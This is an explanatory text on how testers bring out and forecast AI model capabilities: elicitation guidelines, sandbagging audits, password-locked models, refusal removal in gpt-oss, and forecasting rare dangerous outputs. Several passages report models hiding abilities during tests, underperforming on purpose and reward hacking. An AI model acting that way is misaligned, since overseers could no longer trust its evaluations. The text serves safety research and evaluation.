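Testers can also overestimate what models can do, by more than one might expect. Suppose 21 models each have exactly a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and each tries it ten times. By luck, the highest-scoring model will get about eight right. A tester who took that score at face value would put the achievable rate at nearly 80%, although every model's true rate is 50%.

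Fowler and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how the inflation shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Without the correction, they would have overstated accuracy by 1.2% on average, far less than the gain from choosing a model for each question. The method needs about 50 attempts before the inflation follows a simple formula. They used only ten, but they also checked the method against simulated data and a second statistical model.

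The same two errors affect a tester who tries different prompts on one model. With only a few prompts, the tester may miss the best one, but with hundreds, each run once on a short test, the tester will probably choose one that scored well by luck. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), which concerns simulations of social behaviour, therefore recommends reporting both the number of configurations and the number of runs of each. Testers can also rerun the highest-scoring prompt on new questions to check whether its score was luck.

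### Why failure doesn't show absence

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) points out that a benchmark score doesn't show why a model failed. The model may lack the ability, it may have misunderstood what the tester wanted, or safety training may have suppressed the ability without removing it. When the family's assistant refused to say where the spare key was, a simple benchmark would have marked the refusal as a wrong answer, as if the assistant didn't know.

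Prompting and fine-tuning can show that a model has an ability, but as Anwar and colleagues note, they can't rigorously show that it lacks one. Even after many failed attempts, a different prompt might work.

In principle, researchers could do better by looking inside the model. If they identified every computation in its network and found none that adds numbers, they would have strong evidence that it can't add in a single pass, whatever the prompt. Anwar and colleagues discuss this approach but say technical problems currently limit its use. They also suggest an easier step, which is to state the range of inputs a claim covers, for example that a model reliably adds whole numbers below 1,000. This makes a positive claim more precise and shows which inputs nobody has tested.

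Anwar and colleagues also warn that tasks easy for people may be hard for models, and vice versa. GPT-4 counted less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number, such as 83, than when it was a common one, such as 100. But Gemini 1.5 learned to translate English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching material in its prompt, which might take a person several weeks. A tester who starts with easy tasks and stops when the model begins to fail could therefore miss that the model can do some tasks that seem harder.

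A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, or underperform on purpose. Either possibility weakens a negative result, because the model's behaviour in the test might not show what it would do in ordinary use.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

A red team can follow up on anything odd, so it can find abilities that no benchmark covers, but only if someone notices them. People with access to GPT-4's base model reportedly discovered by accident that it could infer who had written a text. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, tried to use it as a writing assistant by setting up a simulated conversation about a piece he was working on. The simulated assistant kept attributing the piece to Drexler. A programmer gave the base model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to her collection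 of drafts, with her name in it.

These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how often the model guessed wrong. But if it did recognize the writers, it had to infer who they were from the style and subject, because no training document could have stated who wrote a new draft.

A typical red team could have missed this. Its members might have concentrated on weapons, hacking and fraud and never thought to ask. They would also have needed to recognize a correct answer. Drexler knew he had written the text, but a tester who had copied it from somewhere might have assumed the model had made up the name. Many testers also see only the chat version of a model, which post-training may have made less likely to guess. GPT-4's chat version often declined to answer questions it treated as too speculative, even when it apparently had the information.

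In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes pasting her unpublished drafts into each new model and asking it to guess the author. Earlier models generally gave flattering wrong answers. In April 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, the model named her, even from writing she had done in high school. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that a friend got the same result on another computer. Piper also got it when she connected to the model directly, without an account profile that might have identified her. Opus 4.7 even recognized her writing in a student's progress report and in fiction, which are much less like her published work than a political column is.

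In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) repeated the experiment. Claude denied knowing who Stevens was, but it reliably identified the writing of Stevens, who describes himself as a very minor internet personality. A tester who had only asked Claude what it knew about him would have missed this ability.

It isn't clear when Claude became able to recognize people's writing. One commenter on the forum post *Claude doesn't know who you are* reported that it had recognized theirs since Opus 4.5. Another thought that models had probably had the ability for much longer, because small differences in post-training seemed to determine whether they showed it. That commenter suggested testing this by comparing a base model with its finished version. These are opinions, and the comments don't include results from that test.

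Later in 2026, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can identify a writer from a single text, given a simple prompt and no web access, tools or list of possible writers. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the correct username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing the model had seen in training and on how much it reasoned.

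Desai and colleagues found that a model's answer when asked how familiar it was with someone predicted whether it could recognize their writing. Stevens's experience may therefore be an exception, or the answer may depend on how the model is asked. The study tested the latest models, so we can't tell from it how much of this GPT-4 could have done in 2023. Some of the apparent improvement since then may be real progress, and some may be an older ability that testers hadn't brought out.

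A correct answer is harder to recognize when nobody on the team already knows it. If a model proposes an unfamiliar route to a chemical, a chemist may judge it plausible, but only a laboratory test can show that it works. A team with a week left will probably record the route as unconfirmed and test something else.

Testers also have limited time, and a popular chatbot's users will outnumber any team a developer could hire. As an invented example, suppose 20 people test a model for ten working days and each holds 50 conversations a day. They will have 10,000 conversations. If users of the finished product have a million conversations a day, they will reach 10,000 in about a quarter of an hour.

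### What 1,000 failures allow

Testers sometimes run the same kind of trial many times and never see a success. As with pass@k, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/*n* for large *n*. After 1,000 failures, the bound is about 0.3%. A model with a true success rate of 0.3% would still fail 1,000 times in a row about one time in 20.

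| Trials without a success | Highest rate still allowed | Successes in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | About 1 |

After 1,000 trials without a success, the true rate may be zero, but a developer expecting a million uses still can't rule out 3,000 successes. That many might not matter for cooking advice, but even one in a million uses could matter for help with a biological weapon. Testers can lower this upper limit only by running more trials or by forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples.

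The limit is also too low if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 1,000 trials consist of ten prompts with 100 attempts at each. They show that those ten prompts rarely work, but they cover only ten prompts. If none of the ten succeeds, up to 26% of all such prompts might still work. Trying 1,000 different prompts once each would give much more information about the range of prompts, but less about any single one.

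Testers can also miss a success because it looks like a mistake or needs an experiment to confirm. If they recognize only half of all successes, 1,000 apparent failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.6%.

A good red team may provide stronger evidence than this arithmetic suggests. Its members look for weak points and build on near misses, so finding nothing in 1,000 attempts is more reassuring than finding nothing with 1,000 random questions. There is no formula for how much more reassuring, because it depends on how good they are at searching. If they all have the same blind spot, another 1,000 attempts may add almost no evidence.

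### Real use is a different kind of trial

The calculation assumes that people will use the model as the testers did, but they often won't. A tester might ask one question about a chemical process and record a poor answer. A chemist can supply unpublished measurements, correct the model's mistakes and return the next day with the results of an experiment. The model might have failed without the chemist's help, but the developer still needs to know what the two could achieve together.

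A model may also gain tools after testing. A developer might test it without web access, and a customer might then connect it to a search engine, a private database or another company's model. A search engine could supply the facts that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked.

Users also learn from each other. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 reliably gets a model to do something its developer believes it can't do. A test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including one that works. But once somebody posts one online, anyone can copy it. Among people who want that result, the success rate could rise from almost zero to almost 100% in a day, without any change to the model.

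## How close can testers get to a model's ceiling before release?

Testers can't prove they have seen the best a model can do, because somebody may later write a better prompt or harness. They can decide which people they need to match, put in about as much effort as those people would, and add a margin for later improvements. In experiments with deliberately hidden skills, a little training often brings out nearly all of the hidden ability, provided somebody can show the model correct answers.

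### An elicitation procedure

The research organization METR (2024) published guidelines for testers who want to know what a model could do after moderate further work, without doing all that work themselves. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, particularly the ability to carry out long tasks alone.

Testers begin with the threat they are worried about. METR was mainly concerned about systems that complete harmful tasks without human help, perhaps after somebody has stolen the weights and fine-tuned them. A test of the model as the developer sells it would understate that threat and miss what the public might achieve with clever prompts and tools. A developer could also pass such a test by training the model to fail the particular tasks in it.

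In a companion protocol, METR (2024) aims for an evaluation that a small team can finish in about a month for a few million dollars. On each task, the model gets a computing budget of at least twice what a person's labour would cost. If an expert would charge $800, the model gets at least $1,600. By comparison, AISI's most expensive security runs at 50 million tokens cost less than $60.

Testers then divide their tasks into a development set, which they may study as closely as they like, and a test set, which they keep for the final score. They give the model their best harness and, if needed, some training in following instructions and using tools. If they have several versions of the model or harness, they use the one that scores highest.

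The main work is finding out why the model fails. METR sorts failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it wherever it appears, even in the final test |
| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the development tasks, then count any failures left in the final test |
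| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Choose either of the two treatments above |

The family's assistant refused to say where the spare key was, which was a spurious failure. METR wants testers to correct spurious failures because anyone else could remove them with little effort. Better prompts, tools or fine-tuning may also fix real failures, so testers try all three on the development tasks. They must not train the model on solutions to the test tasks, because a higher score might then come from recalling those solutions.

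The score depends on how testers correct spurious failures. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 test tasks, fails 20 for spurious reasons and fails 30 for real ones. If testers leave the failures alone, the score is 50. METR allows testers to count all 20 spurious failures as successes, which gives 70, but the model might have failed some of those tasks anyway. If testers instead fix the problems and rerun the 20 tasks, and the model passes 12, the score is 62. Rerunning the tasks gives the best estimate but takes the most work.

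People can also disagree about which failures are spurious and which are real. METR suggests that a bad habit is spurious if an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, and the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. An outside reviewer can check the testers' classifications by reading the records of failed runs.

Some patterns should make testers suspicious of their own results. If a model often fails easy tasks, they probably elicited it badly. If it does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, they may have tailored the prompts and tools too closely to the first set. If the score falls after they discard or repeat faulty runs, somebody may be trying to make the model look weak.

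At the end, testers declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance. They don't have to rule out that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works. Ideally, METR would have a second team check the declaration by trying to beat the score.

### Adding a margin

Even an accurate score will become out of date as people find better ways to use the model. METR therefore recommends raising the score to allow for these later gains before comparing it with a safety threshold.

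Its example of a score is a time horizon. METR groups tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, level 1 covers four to 16 minutes, and each later level covers tasks four times as long as the one before. Testers add up the model's average success rates on all the levels to get a total, *L*. The horizon in hours is

*H* = 4ᴸ ÷ 60

A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none above them, has an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Suppose testers expect better prompts and tools to raise those rates to 100%, 98%, 92%, 75% and 35% within a year. *L* would then be 4, and the horizon about 4.3 hours. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards once a model's horizon reached three hours, this model would trigger them only if testers added the margin for expected improvements.

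It is hard to know how large to make the margin. METR made rough estimates from its own attempts to improve GPT-4 agents, but it gives reasons why they could be too high or too low. The tasks may have suited those agents unusually well, which would exaggerate the gains, but a team with access to the weights could probably have achieved more.

METR offered a cautious rule of thumb that releasing a model with a horizon under an hour, or scaling it up fourfold, was unlikely to create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. That rule is of little use for judging the strongest models today, since AISI, using a different method, estimates that some can do 14-hour security tasks.

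METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. If a developer's own team tried for a month to improve a model's performance and failed, METR considered that moderately good evidence that nobody else would make large gains without great effort. The team might still have missed a simple trick, or general progress in building agents might later make the improvement easy.

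Outside testers may also get less than a month. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model and could not confidently set an upper limit on its abilities. Small changes to the harness had substantially improved its performance, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

### Testing the methods on hidden skills

If a model doesn't improve, testers can't tell whether it has reached its ceiling or their methods are weak. Researchers have studied this by hiding a skill in a model and checking which methods bring it back.

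Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker one. The researchers could use the password to confirm that the skill was still there, then try to recover it without the password:

| What they used | What they recovered |
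|---|---|
| Correct examples of long answers, such as programs | Usually most of the hidden performance, often from one example |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Examples written by a weaker model | Often only part of it, however many examples they used |
| A way to score answers, but no good examples | Most of it in programming, much less in mathematics |

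A long answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize, which may be why one long answer was often enough. In the last case, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which did poorly in mathematics because the locked models gave too few correct answers to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude model. The result for weaker examples suggests that this test might have missed some of what Claude 3 could do if those examples were poor.

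These models had not been built to deceive a determined investigator. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at AISI set up a harder test with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid some of their abilities during tests. A second team had to work out which two.

In the first round, the second team spent up to 160 hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal calculations. It judged only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In the second round, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models, but judged only two correctly.

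Training was much better at bringing out hidden skills than at identifying the models that hid them. Training on a single correct example from a task restored full performance on that task in both sandbagging models. The team ran out of time to try this on one of the models, so the researchers confirmed that result after the game. Training on a different task helped with the model that hid its abilities broadly, but not with the one that hid a single skill.

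Training models to stop refusing requests did not help. Taylor and colleagues say that Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) and others had recovered hidden skills this way, but often with training data much closer to the test tasks.

The training also improved some of the harmless models. One gained ten points on a science test, which made the team more suspicious of it. This is less of a problem for a tester who only wants to know what a model can do, because a user could get the same gain.

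However, training makes the original overhang harder to measure. One sandbagging model did 13 points better with its password but about 35 points better after training on an example, so the training did more than recover the hidden skill. Training on one game of tic-tac-toe raised most models to nearly 100%, but only because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

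Researchers are also making the hidden skills harder to recover. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a model whose skill stayed largely hidden after the amounts of training they chose for their main tests, but appeared after more training.

In all these experiments, the model had already learned the skill and could use it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a skill hidden for other reasons might be less prominent in the model, and so harder to bring out. The best method also requires a correct example, and nobody can write one for a proof that mathematicians haven't found. These experiments are therefore much weaker evidence about derivable capabilities than about skills a model has but isn't showing.

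### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it by fine-tuning.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains the reasoning behind such tests. The testers play the part of attackers. If they are at least as capable as the real attackers and still can't make the model dangerous, that is evidence that the real attackers would fail too.

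Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialized data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. Then they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to improve it in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in computer security, where it could use a command line.

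They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, whose refusals they had also removed, and with three open-weight models:

| Biology tests | Compared with | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four tests | o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the other three |
| OpenAI's four tests | DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | About level with the best of them or slightly ahead on three tests, clearly ahead on the fourth |
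| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | o3 | Similar on average |
| Four tests by SecureBio | DeepSeek R1 with a browser | About 3 to 5 points better on average |

In computer security, fine-tuned gpt-oss also did worse than o3. Taking the model's most common answer from several attempts did not improve its results on the two biology tests where the researchers used this method.

One biology test shows why testers need to remove refusals. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, the model scored higher than human experts.

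OpenAI's framework has a threshold called High, which in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that threshold. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or computer security.

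The study is reasonably strong evidence about attackers who use similar methods and have similar resources. If anything, it overstates gpt-oss's capabilities relative to other open-weight models, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools. Those models' true ceilings were probably higher than their scores.

The study also found that removing about half of the biology-related text from gpt-oss's training data had no clear effect on the model. Its biology scores were about as high as its general ability would suggest, judging by another OpenAI model trained without that reduction. *Deep Ignorance* had shown that careful filtering can remove knowledge, but halving the text on a subject is a much weaker measure.

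METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent. Seven of the recommendations concerned elicitation, and six asked for more evaluations and benchmarks. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures and the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. If OpenAI had elicited gpt-oss badly on that test, it could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the whole model.

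OpenAI ran fine-tuning experiments in response to recommendations from METR and other reviewers. Wallace and colleagues created training data specifically for finding errors in laboratory procedures, but gpt-oss remained below the expert level at this task.

The reviewers assessed OpenAI's fine-tuning methods and results but did no fine-tuning themselves because, OpenAI says, repeating the work would have taken too many resources. They could point out weaknesses over several weeks, but they couldn't independently check whether a different approach would have produced a stronger model. An independent check matters here because OpenAI had an interest in a result that allowed the release.

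### What could a given attacker achieve?

Developers had begun to make elicitation part of their safety rules before the gpt-oss study. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to use fine-tuning when testing models for dangerous abilities. The gpt-oss model card includes the principle that tests should cover "a reasonable range of ways" in which an attacker could feasibly modify an open-weight model. The principle doesn't specify how much money, time or skill testers should assume an attacker has.

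Goemans and colleagues want testers to make those assumptions explicit. They think a model's absolute ceiling is becoming too difficult to find, and that developers should instead ask what an actor with particular resources could get the model to do within a particular time. The budget *B* introduced earlier would then describe a specific attacker's resources and time.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 0.1% of attempts, and each attempt costs $10. A person with $500 can make 50 attempts and has about a 5% chance of at least one success. A group with $50,000 can make 5,000 attempts and has a 99% chance. If both would recognize a success, only the group can count on the model to complete the task.

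Testers have some hope of applying this standard, because they can set up a team with the attacker's budget and skills and see how far it gets. They still have to judge who the likely attackers are, and a wrong judgment would make even a careful test misleading. Some attackers also have resources testers can't get, such as classified data. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national security authorities on those cases.

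The answer also changes as computing gets cheaper. At $1 per attempt, the person with $500 would have a 39% chance of success. A free public harness can have a similar effect. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend testing models again after release, when new techniques appear.

To know when to test a model again, developers could follow benchmark leaderboards, research papers, software-sharing sites and social media, and exchange information about attacks with other organizations. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 result, for example, gave other developers a reason to repeat any test whose harness had discarded the model's reasoning between turns. Public sources won't reveal everything, because state-sponsored attackers have little reason to publish their methods. In late 2025, one such group from China built a complex harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

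Governments have started to require some monitoring of this kind. Goemans and colleagues note that most company frameworks and many laws focus on what happens before release, but that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires monitoring once a model is on the market. Retesting would become even more important if future models kept learning during use, because the model in use would then differ slightly from the one that passed the test.

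One objection is that controlling the best models should control most of the danger if the base model is still the main constraint. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known successes with elaborate harnesses, including Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier.

They reply that more people can still gain dangerous abilities as cheaper models and better tools spread, so they want to add to the testing and control of models, not replace it.

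AISI's simulated network attack gives the objection some support, since new models improved the results far more than larger token budgets did. But a developer about to release a model has already fixed its weights, so the margin has to cover gains from more computing time or a better harness, not from later base models.

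## Can untested capability be forecast?

Testers who add a margin to a score are making a forecast. Goemans and colleagues want developers to go further and invest in methods for forecasting capability overhang. The easiest forecasts concern a finished model and a named behaviour, such as how often in a million conversations the model will explain how to make a poison. It is harder to predict what a larger model will do before anyone has trained it, and harder still to predict an ability that nobody has thought of. Researchers have made progress with named behaviours but little with unnamed ones.

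### From a thousand questions to a million

If a model fails on all 1,000 test questions, testers can say only that its success rate is probably below 0.3%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from the same 1,000 questions by measuring how close each one came to succeeding. A question that the model refuses to answer may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous reply, a chance the paper calls the question's elicitation probability.

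Researchers can usually measure how likely a model is to produce a particular harmful sentence without millions of attempts, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives the sentence's tokens.

The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

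−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*⁻ᵏ

They estimate *c* and *k* from the ten riskiest questions in the sample. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log *Q* by the same factor.

Suppose testers ask 1,000 questions. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the tenth riskiest, which represents the top 1%, has one in 100 million. In powers of ten, −log *Q* falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The testers can then continue the series:

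| Number of questions | −log₁₀ *Q* | Elicitation probability of the riskiest question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | About 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | About 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 2.5 | About 1 in 340 | Forecast |

Asking each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly produce no dangerous reply. But among a million questions from users, the riskiest should produce a dangerous reply about once in 340 attempts, so somebody who kept repeating it would soon get one. Small risks also add up even when no question is especially risky. If half a million questions each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous reply, the chance of getting at least one is 39%.

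Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with the riskiest of up to 90,000 other questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 questions to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the questions, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while their method underestimated it 34% of the time.

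A factor of ten is a wide margin. If the forecast is one in 340, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 34 to one in 3,400. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and counted any that contained a key term, a measure closer to what a real attacker wants. They correctly predicted whether the riskiest question would work in more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

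Red teams can use such forecasts to decide how to spend their budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack questions. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

These tests extended the sample by at most a factor of 1,000, while popular models answer billions of questions. Their test questions and later questions also came from the same source, but real attackers change their questions when the old ones fail. A bigger limitation for estimating an overhang is that somebody had to name the behaviour first, and nobody can calculate the probability of a particular proof or recipe without knowing what it says. Most of the tests also concerned whether a model would state dangerous facts that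 it presumably already stored.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed for this measurement by using importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues had suggested. Researchers adjust a model's internal values to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and then correct for how much more likely the change made each reply. If a reply is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The same number of ordinary samples would have a 5% chance of including at least one such reply.

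Even a precise estimate applies only to the prompts used to produce it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing in response to ordinary prompts. The estimates varied substantially with both the model and the choice of prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its test questions resemble real ones by reusing ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and a grading model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast, so this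 method doesn't need a curve.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, the predicted and actual rates were generally within a factor of two to five of each other, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, replaying conversations got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that have caused trouble before.

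The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that their method did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. It did do better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

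Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training but isn't what the developer wanted. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

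The same behaviour is the best evidence that replaying conversations can reveal something nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later applied their method to that model and found that an automated search of the replies would have detected the behaviour before release.

Replaying old conversations is less likely to reveal hidden skills, because users asked the old model for things they thought it might do. If the new model can identify an anonymous writer and the old one couldn't, few of those conversations will include such a request. Each replay also covers only a single reply, so it reveals little about what a determined user could achieve over several days. Very rare behaviour is also a problem, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* notes. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind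 of misbehaviour at about 3 cases per 100,000 replies, so misbehaviour just below that threshold could still occur about 30 times in a million replies.

### Extending the token budget

Testers can also score a model at several compute budgets and extrapolate to a larger one. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* examines results from five mathematics and programming benchmarks on which a model made many attempts at each problem. Scores between about 20% and 80% usually form a straight line when plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. The line must eventually flatten, because no score can exceed 100%.

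The line may bend much earlier. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. A model solves 20 of them about once in ten attempts, 20 once in 100, 20 once in 1,000 and 20 once in 10,000, and can never solve the last 20. Each tenfold increase in attempts then adds roughly 20 points until the score levels off at 80%. A tester who stopped at 1,000 attempts would see a line that seemed to be heading for 100%.

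The curve's shape also depends on the task. In AISI's tests, performance in the simulated network attack was still rising at the largest budget, while HealthBench scores levelled off early. Testers who have seen a steady rise up to 100 million tokens can reasonably expect some further gain at 200 million, but a forecast for 100 billion would be little more than a guess. Each curve also applies only to the harness used to measure it. Extrapolating GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in the Standard harness would not have predicted how well it did in the other one.

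### When will a larger model learn the task?

Developers can predict some of a future model's scores very well once smaller models have begun to improve. OpenAI forecast part of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But if every existing model still scores no better than chance on a test, a graph of their scores is flat, and developers can't tell from it when scores will rise.

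Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning can give an early sign of a capability. A small model that fails at a task when prompted may begin to succeed after training on examples of the task. With more examples, even less capable models can begin to succeed.

They measured how capable a model was by its pretraining loss, which is essentially its log-perplexity. They took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, from different points in its training, and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples. For each number, they estimated the loss at which the score rose above chance. They then fitted the formula

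*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)ᵃ + *C*

where *E* is the loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on *D* examples, and *k*, *a* and *C* come from the data. To predict when a model will manage without fine-tuning, they set *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

In an invented case where *a* is 1, the ability might appear at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 5,120 examples, 2.1 on 1,280 and 2.0 on 320. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers the required loss by 0.1. Three more cuts reduce the number to five, so with five examples in a prompt and no fine-tuning, the ability should appear at a loss of about 1.7.

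Snell and colleagues checked their predictions against larger OpenLLaMA models that had already acquired the abilities:

| Benchmark | Subject | How much more training computing the ability needed than the models behind the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions from many academic subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
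| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Using all the copies of the small model, they predicted the required loss to within 0.1 on every benchmark, and often more closely. Even an error of 0.1 can be substantial. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are only about 0.08 apart on OpenAI's scale, although the two scales use different text and aren't directly comparable. Their forecast also covers only a fourfold increase in computing, while OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast covered a thousandfold increase.

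Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which no version of LLaMA 2 solved more than 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a version with about 325 billion parameters would start to do better, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require a larger model trained on the same data. Later models don't show whether the forecast was right, because developers trained them on different text and in different ways.

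Researchers disagree about what causes sudden jumps, and the answer affects how useful such methods are. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that many jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If a model must get every token right to earn a mark, steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden leap. In that case, testers could switch to a smoother score and extend its curve. Snell and colleagues tried this with the probability that models gave to the right answer, but still found jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

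Another approach, which Snell and colleagues attribute to Ruan and colleagues (2024), uses correlations across many model families. If models that do well at logic puzzles have also tended to do well at programming, a new model's puzzle scores help predict its programming score. This approach uses models that other companies have already paid to train. Its predictions can be wrong if the models share a bias or a new model departs from the pattern. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that benchmark makers choose tasks with existing models in mind. Two measures of progress may therefore agree because they share a distortion.

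Both approaches date from 2024, before reasoning models changed how developers improve performance. Snell and colleagues warn that their formula may not hold for models with a different design or kind of training. The formula also needs a task and training examples, so developers can use it to predict when a known ability will appear, but not to work out which abilities to look for.

### Will the next model do it by default?

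Clark offered a simpler rule in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic unveiled its model Mythos. According to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), he said the work behind Mythos began when Anthropic realized people could train existing models to specialize in cybersecurity. The company concluded that the next very large model would have such abilities "sort of inherent to it", without anyone having to elicit them. Mythos could indeed find flaws in applications and operating systems.

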